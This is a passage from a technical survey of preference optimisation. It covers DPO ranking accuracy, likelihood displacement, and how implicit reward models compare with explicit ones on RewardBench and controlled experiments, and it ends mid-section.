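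When a developer ranks existing answers, for instance to filter a dataset, nobody samples from the policy, so Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't apply. The log-ratio is then the natural choice for a DPO model, provided the reference is the right one. The raw margin is still the right measure of which answer the policy is more likely to write.

For predicting human labels, neither argument settles the matter, because it depends on whether the reference's own order contains information about quality. The RewardBench results suggest that this varies by task. An evaluator can estimate it by fitting a weight w on separate labelled pairs:

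score = policy's raw margin − w × reference's raw margin

A weight of 0 gives the raw margin, and a weight of 1 gives the reference-normalised margin. The worked pair changes sign at w = 36/41, or about 0.88, so a small departure from full subtraction can reverse the result when the reference's margin is large. The fitted weight may also compensate for length, because length strongly affects the reference's raw margin. Adding the length difference as a separate term, as in the earlier regression, helps separate the effect of length from that of the reference.

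## Why preference training widens margins but seldom reverses rankings

Preference training usually raises reward accuracy but barely changes ranking accuracy. The preferred answer also often becomes less probable during training.

### Ranking accuracy before and after training

Chen and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure ranking accuracy systematically, across 14 open models and six datasets. Ten of the models were base models or had only been fine-tuned on example answers, and four had been through preference training with DPO or RLHF. The table compares each of those four with the model it was built from, on AlpacaFarm pairs without ties.

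| Model before → after | Raw ranking accuracy | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → DPO version | 41.9% → 42.1% | 53.2% → 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT → DPO version | 41.5% → 42.1% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 42.1% → 40.2% | 53.0% → 53.4% |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 40.4% → 39.1% | 53.6% → 55.6% |

No score changed by more than about 2 points, and the changes went in both directions. In the paper's main table, the four tuned chat models score 40–42% on the raw measure and 53–54% on the length-normalised one. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, scored about the same on the raw measure, at 40.2%. The table's figures for the tuned Gemma match the appendix row for the untuned one, which may be an error but hardly affects the result.

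Raw scores below 50% are consistent with people tending to prefer the longer answer. The length-normalised scores are only slightly above chance. Many developers don't document their training data, so these models may never have trained on pairs like AlpacaFarm's. We therefore can't conclude from the scores alone that training failed on the data it used.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on newer models. The closest measurement is in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, where Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and found a positive raw margin on 55.9% of the evaluation pairs. That is higher than on AlpacaFarm, possibly because length differences in UltraFeedback are close to balanced.

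*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports a ranking accuracy of 64.7% for a similar model trained with DPO on the same dataset. It defines ranking accuracy by raw probabilities, but also states that for most methods a score computed from transformed log-probabilities has the same sign as the raw log-probability margin. Length normalisation can change the sign, as the worked pair shows, so it is unclear which rule produced the paper's figures.

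RM-Bench varies the style of answers separately from their quality. Four DPO models tested on it were 90–92% accurate when the preferred answer had the better style and 13–19% accurate when it had the worse one, averaging 53–56% overall. The models' rankings mostly followed style, whichever rule was used.

### What a perfectly trained model would do

Part of the shortfall comes from the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues estimate this part by calculating the ranking accuracy of a policy that optimises the objective perfectly. With α again as the share of raters who prefer the preferred answer, their formula in logarithms is

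optimal raw margin = reference's raw margin + log[α/(1 − α)] / β

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this sum is positive. For the worked pair, with a margin of −41 nats under the reference and β = 0.1, the sum becomes positive at the 98.4% threshold mentioned earlier.

When all four of AlpacaFarm's raters agree, α is 1 and the formula gives an infinite margin, so Chen and colleagues set the dissenting share to 0.001. The last term of the formula then has these values in nats.

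| Raters who agree | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 110 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 4, treated as 99.9% | 691 | 69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |

With β = 0.1 and four agreeing raters, the worked pair would change order. But four raters can easily agree even when some of the population would disagree with them. If 95% of the population agreed with them, the term would be only 29 nats and the order would stay wrong.

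Chen and colleagues calculated the idealised accuracy for five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because they didn't know which value some developers had used. The median was 93–99% for raw log-probabilities and 73–98% for length-normalised ones. Actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower, a difference they call the alignment gap.

The size of this gap is doubtful. At β = 10 the formula shifts the margin of even a unanimous pair by only 0.69 nats. That could correct few raw margins, so the idealised raw accuracy should be close to the reference model's own accuracy of about 40%. Yet the lowest published values are 67–91%. The length-normalised values have a different problem, because the formula's last term applies to whole answers rather than per token. Adding 69 nats to a margin of 0.10 nats per token makes almost any reference error look correctable, but over a 100-token answer the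 same change is only 0.69 nats per token.

A gap probably remains when β is small. At β = 0.01, agreement among three of four raters corresponds to a 110-nat change in the margin, which is enough to correct the ranking of the pair in the worked example and many others.

### The loss at which a pair changes order

A second theorem from Chen and colleagues gives the DPO loss a pair must reach for the policy to rank it correctly. The loss for one pair is −log σ(βm), where σ is the sigmoid and m the reference-normalised margin. If the reference prefers the wrong answer by c nats, the raw margin reaches zero when m = c. So the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(βc).

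For the worked pair with β = 0.1, this threshold is −log σ(4.1), or about 0.016. The loss began at log 2, about 0.69, and is 0.47 at the pair's current margin of +5. It has fallen by about a third, but the policy has gained only 5 of the 41 nats needed to reverse the ranking.

The gradient also shrinks as the loss falls, because each pair's weight, σ(−βm), starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the margin grows. The table shows the threshold and the remaining weight for several reference errors, with β = 0.1.

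| Reference prefers the wrong answer by | Loss needed to correct the order | Weight at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.47 | 76% |
| 10 nats | 0.31 | 54% |
| 20 nats | 0.13 | 24% |
| 41 nats | 0.016 | 3% |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.01% |

A low average loss therefore doesn't imply a high ranking accuracy. At a loss of 0.47, the model ranks the worked pair incorrectly but correctly ranks a pair that the reference model misranked by 3 nats. The theorem only relates a pair's loss to its ranking. Whether training can reach a given loss is an empirical question.

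Yuan and colleagues call this fading of the weight "premature satisfaction" because it happens while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference's raw margin with zero when that margin is negative. The worked pair's weight would then be σ(3.6), or 0.97, instead of 0.38. In their Llama-3-8B experiment, HyPO raised raw ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. Choosing a better reference model is only a partial remedy, since even a reference trained with SimPO ranked the wrong answer higher in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

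The DPO objective is satisfied prematurely only if the aim is to reverse the ranking. If 62% of people prefer the worked pair's preferred answer, a margin of +5 minimizes the expected DPO loss at β = 0.1, and a larger margin would overstate their preference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that HyPO may amplify label errors when the reference correctly disagrees with the label.

### How many pairs changed order in training

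Chen and colleagues then trained models themselves, which removed the uncertainty about training data. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF three times each with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They sorted the pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the model being trained currently did.

Although the loss fell steadily, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had moved to the right one by the time validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already correct, and it made some correct pairs incorrect. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only when the model was overfitting, long after the validation loss had started to rise. Developers who stop training at the lowest validation loss, which most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached after one pass through the data, would miss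 that improvement.

Because these were training pairs, a failure to generalise to new data doesn't explain the result. But the result comes from a single dataset and old models.

Length explains some of the pairs whose ranking didn't change. In the hardest example listed for Pythia-2.8B, a user thanks the assistant for advice about VPN services. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further tips, the dispreferred one is "You're welcome", and the short reply's log-probability under the reference model is 458 nats higher. The loss rose from 0.69 at the start of training to 3.05 at the end, so the margin had moved further against the label.

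The paper's list of easy pairs is less convincing. In one pair, the reference model supposedly favours the preferred answer by 676 nats over a rejected answer of about ten tokens, "What is a twice-baked potato?" The rejected answer would need an average log-probability below −60 nats per token, while guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about −11. Something in the calculation or the listing is probably wrong. An error of scale alone wouldn't change the counts of reversed pairs, because they depend only on the signs of the margins.

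### When both answers become less probable

A growing margin doesn't show whether its two log-probabilities rose or fell. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the DPO loss falls when the preferred answer's change in log-probability from the reference model is greater than the dispreferred answer's, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely.

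*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the training loss also falls. The lost probability goes to other answers. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to answer, in one token, whether it agrees. After fine-tuning the model on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, using ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The probabilities below are averages over the ten runs, taken when the preferred token's probability had fallen the most.

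| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of the same word |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |

The change in the first row is benign, because the exact token "Yes" became rare but the model's output still expressed agreement with another spelling. A log-probability describes one exact string, so even a large fall doesn't show that the meaning of the answer has changed. In the third row, however, some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

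Researchers had earlier attributed the effect to limited model capacity, multi-token answers, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. But this experiment used one training pair and one-token answers, and similar results appeared without the fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a language model represents tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding. To widen the margin, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points the same way.

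Suppose a two-dimensional model gives "No" the vector (−3, 1), "Never" (−4, 0) and "Yes" (3, 1). The first number mostly separates negative from positive answers. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, including their negativity. Moving the hidden embedding by 0.1 times this difference changes the three logits by −0.2, −0.4 and +0.4. If the initial probabilities are 85%, 10% and 5%, they become about 83%, 8% and 9%. The log-probability margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 0.2, but only "Yes" has gained probability. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token, so whether "No" gains probability depends on which effect is larger.

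For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each token matter as well. Razin and colleagues define a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer and S⁻ the sum along the dispreferred one, then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the dispreferred one tends to lower the preferred one too. To test this, separate models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in a dataset's CHES ranking. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers always lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the effect.

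The unadjusted score depends on response length. In the worked pair, the preferred response has 120 tokens and the dispreferred response has 80. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the pair would score 120 × 80 − 120² = −4,800. Swapping the labels would give 80 × 120 − 80² = +3,200. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalised version to select data.

### An experiment on refusals

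Displacement made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues trained them to refuse. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

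Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. These results concern models trained on many near-identical pairs. Because DPO has often improved general instruction-following, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting.

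### Other causes and remedies

Later papers offer other explanations, which could apply alongside similar embeddings. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the shape of the logarithm. If an answer has a probability of 10%, adding 5 percentage points raises its log-probability by 0.41 nats, while removing 5 points lowers it by 0.69. Lowering the dispreferred answer's probability can therefore widen the margin faster than raising the preferred answer's, and may dominate training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar answers in other pairs, and suggests that this can make preferred answers less likely.

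Some decline also follows from the mathematics. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio of policy to reference is minus a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and cannot rise above it. If the answers in a preference dataset resemble such samples, their average log-ratio will tend to fall, although the average for the preferred answers can still rise.

Displacement is still an active problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and its variants, and argues that pairs whose answers look alike to the model may still carry useful information but suit a margin-based loss badly. The proposed remedies act on different parts of training:

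- *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) keeps the log-probabilities in the loss unchanged but multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by a factor and divides the dispreferred answer's by the same factor.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference.
- *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the answer that the reference model would write by always taking its most probable token, but only while the policy's raw margin is negative.

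Only the third remedy directly checks the order of the two answers. Stopping displacement doesn't by itself correct rankings. If the preferred answer in the worked pair gained 20 nats and the dispreferred one stayed the same, there would be no displacement, but the raw margin would still be −21.

### Reading a training log

An evaluator needs the two log-probabilities as well as the loss, the reward accuracy and the margin. The following invented run uses β = 0.1 and evaluates the same 1,000 held-out pairs each time. The margin is reference-normalised, and the log-probabilities, in nats, are summed over each whole answer and then averaged across the pairs.

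| Step | Loss | Reward accuracy | Margin | Preferred log-probability | Dispreferred log-probability | Raw ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 | −170 | −150 | 42% |
| 200 | 0.65 | 62% | +1.5 | −169 | −150.5 | 43% |
| 600 | 0.61 | 68% | +5 | −172 | −157 | 44% |
| 1,200 | 0.68 | 67% | +15 | −190 | −185 | 48% |

In the invented run, the loss, reward accuracy and margin all improve steadily up to step 600. But after step 200 the preferred answers lose probability, and the margin grows only because the dispreferred answers lose more. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the same pattern in a real run, where the preferred log-probability rose slowly and then declined while the dispreferred log-probability fell throughout. By step 1,200 the invented run is overfitting. Its loss is rising again, although the margin has tripled and ranking accuracy is at its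 highest.

Many logs report implicit rewards instead of log-probabilities. At step 600 the preferred answers' average log-ratio is −2 nats, which appears as a reward of −0.2. If the reference is the model that training started from, a negative average reward for preferred answers directly indicates displacement. The DPO listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calculates the rewards of both answers but returns only the loss and the reward accuracy, labelled "dpo_pair_accuracy". A log from that code would therefore show neither displacement nor the policy's own ranking.

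Log-probabilities are hard to compare across training batches because each batch contains different answers, and longer answers have lower summed log-probabilities. Scoring the same set of pairs at every checkpoint avoids this problem. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses a fixed set and subtracts each answer's initial log-probability from its current one.

A fixed set also lets the evaluator count reversals in both directions. At step 0, the policy ranks 420 pairs correctly and 580 incorrectly. The gain of 2 points by step 600 could come from correcting 50 of the 580 and losing 30 of the 420. Training would then have fixed about 9% of the original errors. Grouping the pairs by the size of the reference model's error would show whether those 50 were the ones that needed the smallest change.

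The evaluator can't tell from the log which answers gained the probability that both logged answers lost. To find out, the evaluator has to generate new answers at several checkpoints and either read them or count those with a relevant property, such as being refusals.

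## Agreement with human labels compared with trained reward models

A DPO model's implicit rewards and an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can both predict human labels. The explicit model is usually more accurate, but the gap depends on how the test pairs differ from the training pairs, and in some tests the implicit rewards do better.

### Published models on RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues ran more than 80 published models on RewardBench, including explicit reward models and DPO models. Besides the four main sections, they averaged accuracy over four older test sets, which they call Prior Sets. These contain crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness, the comparisons that Askell and colleagues wrote, Reddit votes, and people's choices between summaries. The table uses unweighted means to compare five DPO models with five explicit reward models, all of about 7 to 8 billion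 parameters.

| Section | DPO models: mean (range) | Explicit models: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94% (90–98%) | 98% (97–99%) |
| Chat Hard | 56% (50–63%) | 66% (58–77%) |
| Safety | 65% (53–74%) | 88% (81–92%) |
| Reasoning | 74% (72–78%) | 88% (77–97%) |
| Prior Sets | 51% (48–54%) | 74% (72–75%) |

On Prior Sets, the DPO models did little better than guessing. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 43%, and two others of the same size reached 56%. Extra parameters helped only slightly, raising the Tulu 2 DPO models' score from 47.7% at 7 billion parameters to 52.8% at 70 billion.

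The explicit reward models' 74% average gives equal weight to four test sets on which results differed widely. FsfairX, one of the five models, scored 86% on the 221 pairs from Askell and colleagues but 62% on the 9,000 summary pairs, where disagreement among raters limits how high any model can score.

The table can't isolate the effect of the reward type. It includes the explicit models because they were among the best of their size, and the DPO models to show how similar training works on different base models. Three of the explicit models also start from Llama 3, and Lambert and colleagues report that only large models and those built on Llama 3 did well on both Chat Hard and Reasoning.

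RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, and Zephyr-7B-beta, a DPO model, are both built on Mistral 7B. The DPO model scored slightly higher on Reasoning (77.9% to 77.0%) and higher on Chat Hard (62.7% to 58.1%). The explicit model scored much higher on Safety (87.1% to 61.0%) and Prior Sets (75.3% to 52.2%).

Training data could explain much of the Safety gap. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, yet alpha scored 13 points higher on Safety. Explicit reward models can also do badly on Safety. UltraRM-13B scored about 55% because it usually gave the higher reward to the answer that complied, even when the request was dangerous. One of the DPO models in the table made the same mistake.

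Some explicit models also had an advantage on Prior Sets because their developers had trained them on the training portions of the same datasets. The Starling reward models didn't have this advantage, yet the 7-billion-parameter one averaged 67.9% over the four sets, at least 12 points more than any DPO model of its size listed above. Overlapping data therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

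The training procedures differed too. Developers commonly train explicit reward models for one pass through the data and DPO models for more than one. Only DPO penalises distance from a reference model, and some developers never named the reference model they used.

DPO models did better than trained reward models on certain subsets. In one part of Chat Hard, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. Tulu 2 13B, a DPO model, was right on 71.6% of these pairs, while the 34-billion-parameter Starling reward model was right on 31.3%. On ordinary instruction-following pairs from the same source, Starling led 91% to 75%.

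Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 90.4% on Reasoning, higher than three of the five explicit models in the table. The mathematics part of that score is hard to interpret because people wrote the correct solutions and models wrote the incorrect ones, so a scorer can succeed by recognising human style. A 1.4-billion-parameter explicit model got 95% of these pairs right, but only 49–68% of the code pairs. Another explicit model got 4% of the mathematics pairs right, which is so far below chance that it must have followed some consistent cue other than correctness. Qwen's 84–94% on the code pairs is better evidence, because many of those pairs differ by only one or two tokens.

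These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models in AI2's benchmark paper date from 2024 or earlier, although the paper appeared in a conference volume in April 2025. Implicit rewards can also be tested on the benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2, but its best-of-four accuracies aren't comparable with those above. They can be tested on RM-Bench too, where the DPO models' scores depended mostly on style.

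### Training both types on the same pairs

A fairer comparison trains both types of model from the same language model on the same data. Huang and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds. The two types had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, and saw the pairs in the same order.

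The DPO models had lower validation accuracy than the explicit reward models at all three sizes. Huang and colleagues show the DPO accuracies only in a chart, but report exact accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for the explicit models, from smallest to largest. The validation set tests generalisation as well as fit, since its summaries come from 241 pairings of systems, compared with 47 in the training set.

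The largest explicit model's accuracy also ranged from 58% to 80% depending on the confidence the rater recorded. It was highest at the two ends of the scale, which runs from 1 to 9 with no results at 5. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and found the high accuracy there surprising. The scale may instead run from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, in which case the pairs at both ends would be easy to judge.

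Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons for DPO's lower accuracy:

- The explicit model's loss applies only to the score at the end token, while the DPO loss applies to every token.
- DPO has the extra parameter β.
- An explicit model can change a reward substantially by adjusting its linear layer, while a DPO model has to change the log-probabilities of many tokens.

Identical settings ensure that differences in settings can't explain the results, but they may suit one method better than the other. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used settings chosen separately for each method. Explicit models were trained for one pass, and DPO models for two passes at a lower learning rate with β = 0.03.

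The main experiment used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, with three seeds each. Each model was trained on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or a dataset called Arena, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, which would be 14 out of 27. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The comparisons on other datasets aren't independent, because each trained model appears in five of them, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be chance.

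Data from another source can differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones in both tests.

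Across all five settings with shifted data (three training datasets and the two controlled changes), Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. From context, the drop seems to be relative to the explicit model, although the wording could also mean a drop from the implicit reward's own accuracy on familiar data. Either way, the drop is much smaller than the 23-point gap on RewardBench's Prior Sets, which suggests that differences in data and base models produced most of that gap.

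### Why implicit rewards depend on particular tokens

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* offers an explanation based on how one training step changes the reward of an answer that isn't in the training data. The analysis assumes that training leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. For an explicit model, only the linear layer then changes. If h⁺, h⁻ and h are the hidden embeddings at the end of the preferred, dispreferred and new answers, then

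change in the new answer's reward = η × g × h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here η is the learning rate and g is a positive weight that shrinks as the model fits the pair. The tokens of the new answer matter only through its hidden embedding. Suppose "I agree" has the embedding (2, 1) and "I disagree" has (−2, 1), so their difference is (4, 0). If "That's right" has the embedding (1.5, 0.5) and "That's wrong" has (−1.5, 0.5), their dot products with this difference are +6 and −6. Training on the original pair therefore raises the reward of "That's right" and lowers that of "That's wrong", although neither phrase was in the data.

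An implicit reward model has no such linear layer. If its hidden embeddings are fixed, training changes only the vectors it stores for vocabulary tokens. In an example with one-token answers, "Yes" is preferred to "No". A training step adds a multiple of the prompt's hidden embedding to the vector for "Yes" and subtracts the same amount from the vector for "No". The vectors for "Sure" and "Never" don't change. The probabilities of these two answers may change, because all probabilities must sum to 1, but they change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards remain equal.

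The paper proves this for training sets with one-token answers. On pairs whose answers never occur in training, the implicit reward model's accuracy stays at 50% (counting ties as half correct), however long training continues. The explicit reward model can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden embeddings separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer answers, an implicit reward can even move the wrong way. The change in a new answer's reward is a sum over every pairing of one of its tokens with a token from a training answer. Each term is the dot product of the hidden embeddings just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For the preferred training answer, the coefficient is

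ρ = s − p(new token) − p(training token) + overlap

where s is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Each p is the token's probability in the other token's context. The overlap multiplies the probabilities that the two contexts give each vocabulary token, then adds up the products.

Suppose both contexts are the same and the model gives "great" and "excellent" a probability of 40% each, with the rest spread thinly over other words. The overlap is about 0.32. If the training answer contains "great", the coefficient is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52 for a new answer that also uses "great", but −0.48 for one that uses "excellent", so this term lowers the synonym's reward. The signs are reversed for the dispreferred answer, so training against one bad phrase can raise the reward of another phrase with the same meaning.

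### A test with paraphrased answers

The researchers tested this prediction with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that express agreement, which they labelled preferred, and four that express disagreement. They trained implicit and explicit versions of four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each, updating all the weights. Then they tested the models on paraphrases of the answers.

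Explicit and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate with the original answers. With the paraphrases, explicit models were still 100% accurate, while implicit ones scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new prompts.

An implicit reward that had learned nothing useful about the paraphrases would score near 50%. These rewards scored 2%, which means they nearly always ranked the disagreeing answer above the agreeing one. Reversing their signs would have raised the score to about 98%. Negative coefficients can produce such a reversal, whereas the theorem for one-token answers predicts only ties.

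The test is extreme, because the models saw just eight different answers. Large preference datasets contain many phrasings of the same idea, which gives an implicit reward more chances to learn from shared words. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

### Checking an answer and generating it

Another explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that a DPO model has to both score answers and generate good ones. If generating a correct answer is harder than checking it, having to generate answers might make the model worse at scoring them.

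*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues against this with a theorem. A reward is defined as a verifier if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than any incorrect one. An implicit reward depends on the change in an answer's probability, not on its level, so it can meet this standard even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the factor is about 148. A model that initially found a correct answer once in a billion attempts could become a verifier while still finding one only about once in seven million.

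The accompanying experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a network, and both answers listed its points in some order. Only the preferred answer was a valid cycle. After training Pythia-1B both ways, the researchers obtained these averages over three seeds:

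| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model could check cycles almost perfectly without generating any, so accurate implicit rewards don't require the ability to generate. The result also limits the token explanation, because both answers contain the same points in different orders and no single token could show which was valid. The model must have used the relationships between tokens, which implicit rewards can evidently learn when the test answers use the same vocabulary as the training answers.

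Further tests examined two other differences between the reward types. An explicit reward uses the hidden embedding at the end of the answer, while an implicit reward also depends on the embeddings at every earlier token. Training explicit models on the embeddings at all tokens didn't remove their advantage. This result counts against the first of Huang and colleagues' suggestions, though the test didn't reproduce their experiment. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either.

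The paper also tested a reward computed by showing the language model a prompt and an answer, asking whether the answer is good, and taking the probability of "Yes". The main conclusions about explicit models held for this method too, so using output probabilities doesn't in itself seem to be the problem. The difference is that this method always scores the same token, "Yes", whereas an implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of the answer's own tokens.

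### Results on chat and mathematics data

The largest experiment in the paper trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters both ways, on either UltraFeedback or the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The accuracies below are averages over the six models, three seeds and the test sets in each row.

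| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased and translated pairs | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback variants and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

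The fifth row is the strongest support for the token explanation. Both types had learned to score mathematics almost perfectly, but on mathematics pairs from another source the implicit rewards were no better than chance. However, some of the explicit models' success might come from recognising human style in those pairs.

The UltraFeedback results fit the explanation less well. If new wording especially harmed implicit rewards, paraphrasing or translating the answers should reduce their accuracy more than that of explicit rewards. Instead, implicit rewards lost 4.4 points and explicit rewards lost 8.7, so the gap shrank from 10.6 points to 6.3. The implicit rewards were still less accurate, but most of their disadvantage existed before the wording changed. The paper suggests that even ordinary test answers are a change of wording, since they express familiar kinds of content in new words.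 That is plausible, but it makes the comparison between the first two rows a weaker test of the explanation.

The UltraFeedback result also conflicts with that of Lin and colleagues, who found almost no difference on held-out pairs from the training dataset and included UltraFeedback among their three datasets. The two studies used different language models, and their training settings may also have mattered. Until someone varies these separately, the gap on familiar data remains uncertain, and the size of the disadvantage on UltraFeedback may not be typical.

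### Where log-probability rewards do well

Implicit rewards had their clearest success on mathematics and code after training on general chat, where they were 9.9 points more accurate than explicit rewards (third row of the table). The paper leaves the explanation to future work. Sensitivity to individual tokens may help with code. If two programs differ in a single character, their embeddings at the end of the text may be very similar, while the log-probability of the faulty token can change sharply. The difference in authorship within RewardBench's mathematics pairs may also have contributed.

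In the last row, by contrast, neither type of reward did well. After training on mathematics, the implicit rewards matched the explicit ones only because both scored close to 50% on chat and code. A claim that implicit rewards perform "comparably" in a new domain should therefore include the accuracies.

New prompts can be less of a problem for implicit rewards than new answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* cites a proof by Im and Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts when the possible answers are the same as in training. This condition holds for tasks with a fixed set of responses, such as classifying a message or choosing between a standard agreement and a standard refusal, but not for open-ended chat, where almost every answer is new.

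Log-probabilities can also predict labels without any preference training. Li measured the 61–77% agreement for Qwen2.5 models directly from their log-probabilities per token. The seven best open models on RewardBench in 2024, all explicit reward models, scored 79–89% overall, but on a different mixture of pairs. A language model's own probabilities are a useful starting point when no labels are available, but these results are no reason to prefer them to a good explicit model.

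Implicit rewards are also useful in practice because they can score an unfinished answer. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a partial sum gives a reward for each step of a mathematical solution. Suppose three steps have log-ratios of +3, −5 and +1 nats. With β = 0.1, their rewards are +0.3, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second step is the obvious one to check for an error. An explicit reward model can also score steps by applying its linear layer to the hidden embedding at the end of each one.

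The step rewards add up exactly to the total for the answer, but a low step reward doesn't necessarily mark a mistake. A correct step written in an unusual way could also have a negative log-ratio, which is the kind of error the token explanation predicts. Agreement on whole answers can't show whether low step rewards mark mistakes, because many different sets of step rewards could add up to the same total of −1 nat. An evaluator who wants to use step rewards needs labels for individual steps and should compare both reward types on those labels.

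## Whether higher agreement means better generated answers

Early in preference training, a model's agreement with human labels and the quality of its own answers often improve together, but later one can improve without the other. Agreement is measured on texts that someone else supplied, not on answers the model samples itself.

### Supplied answers and sampled answers

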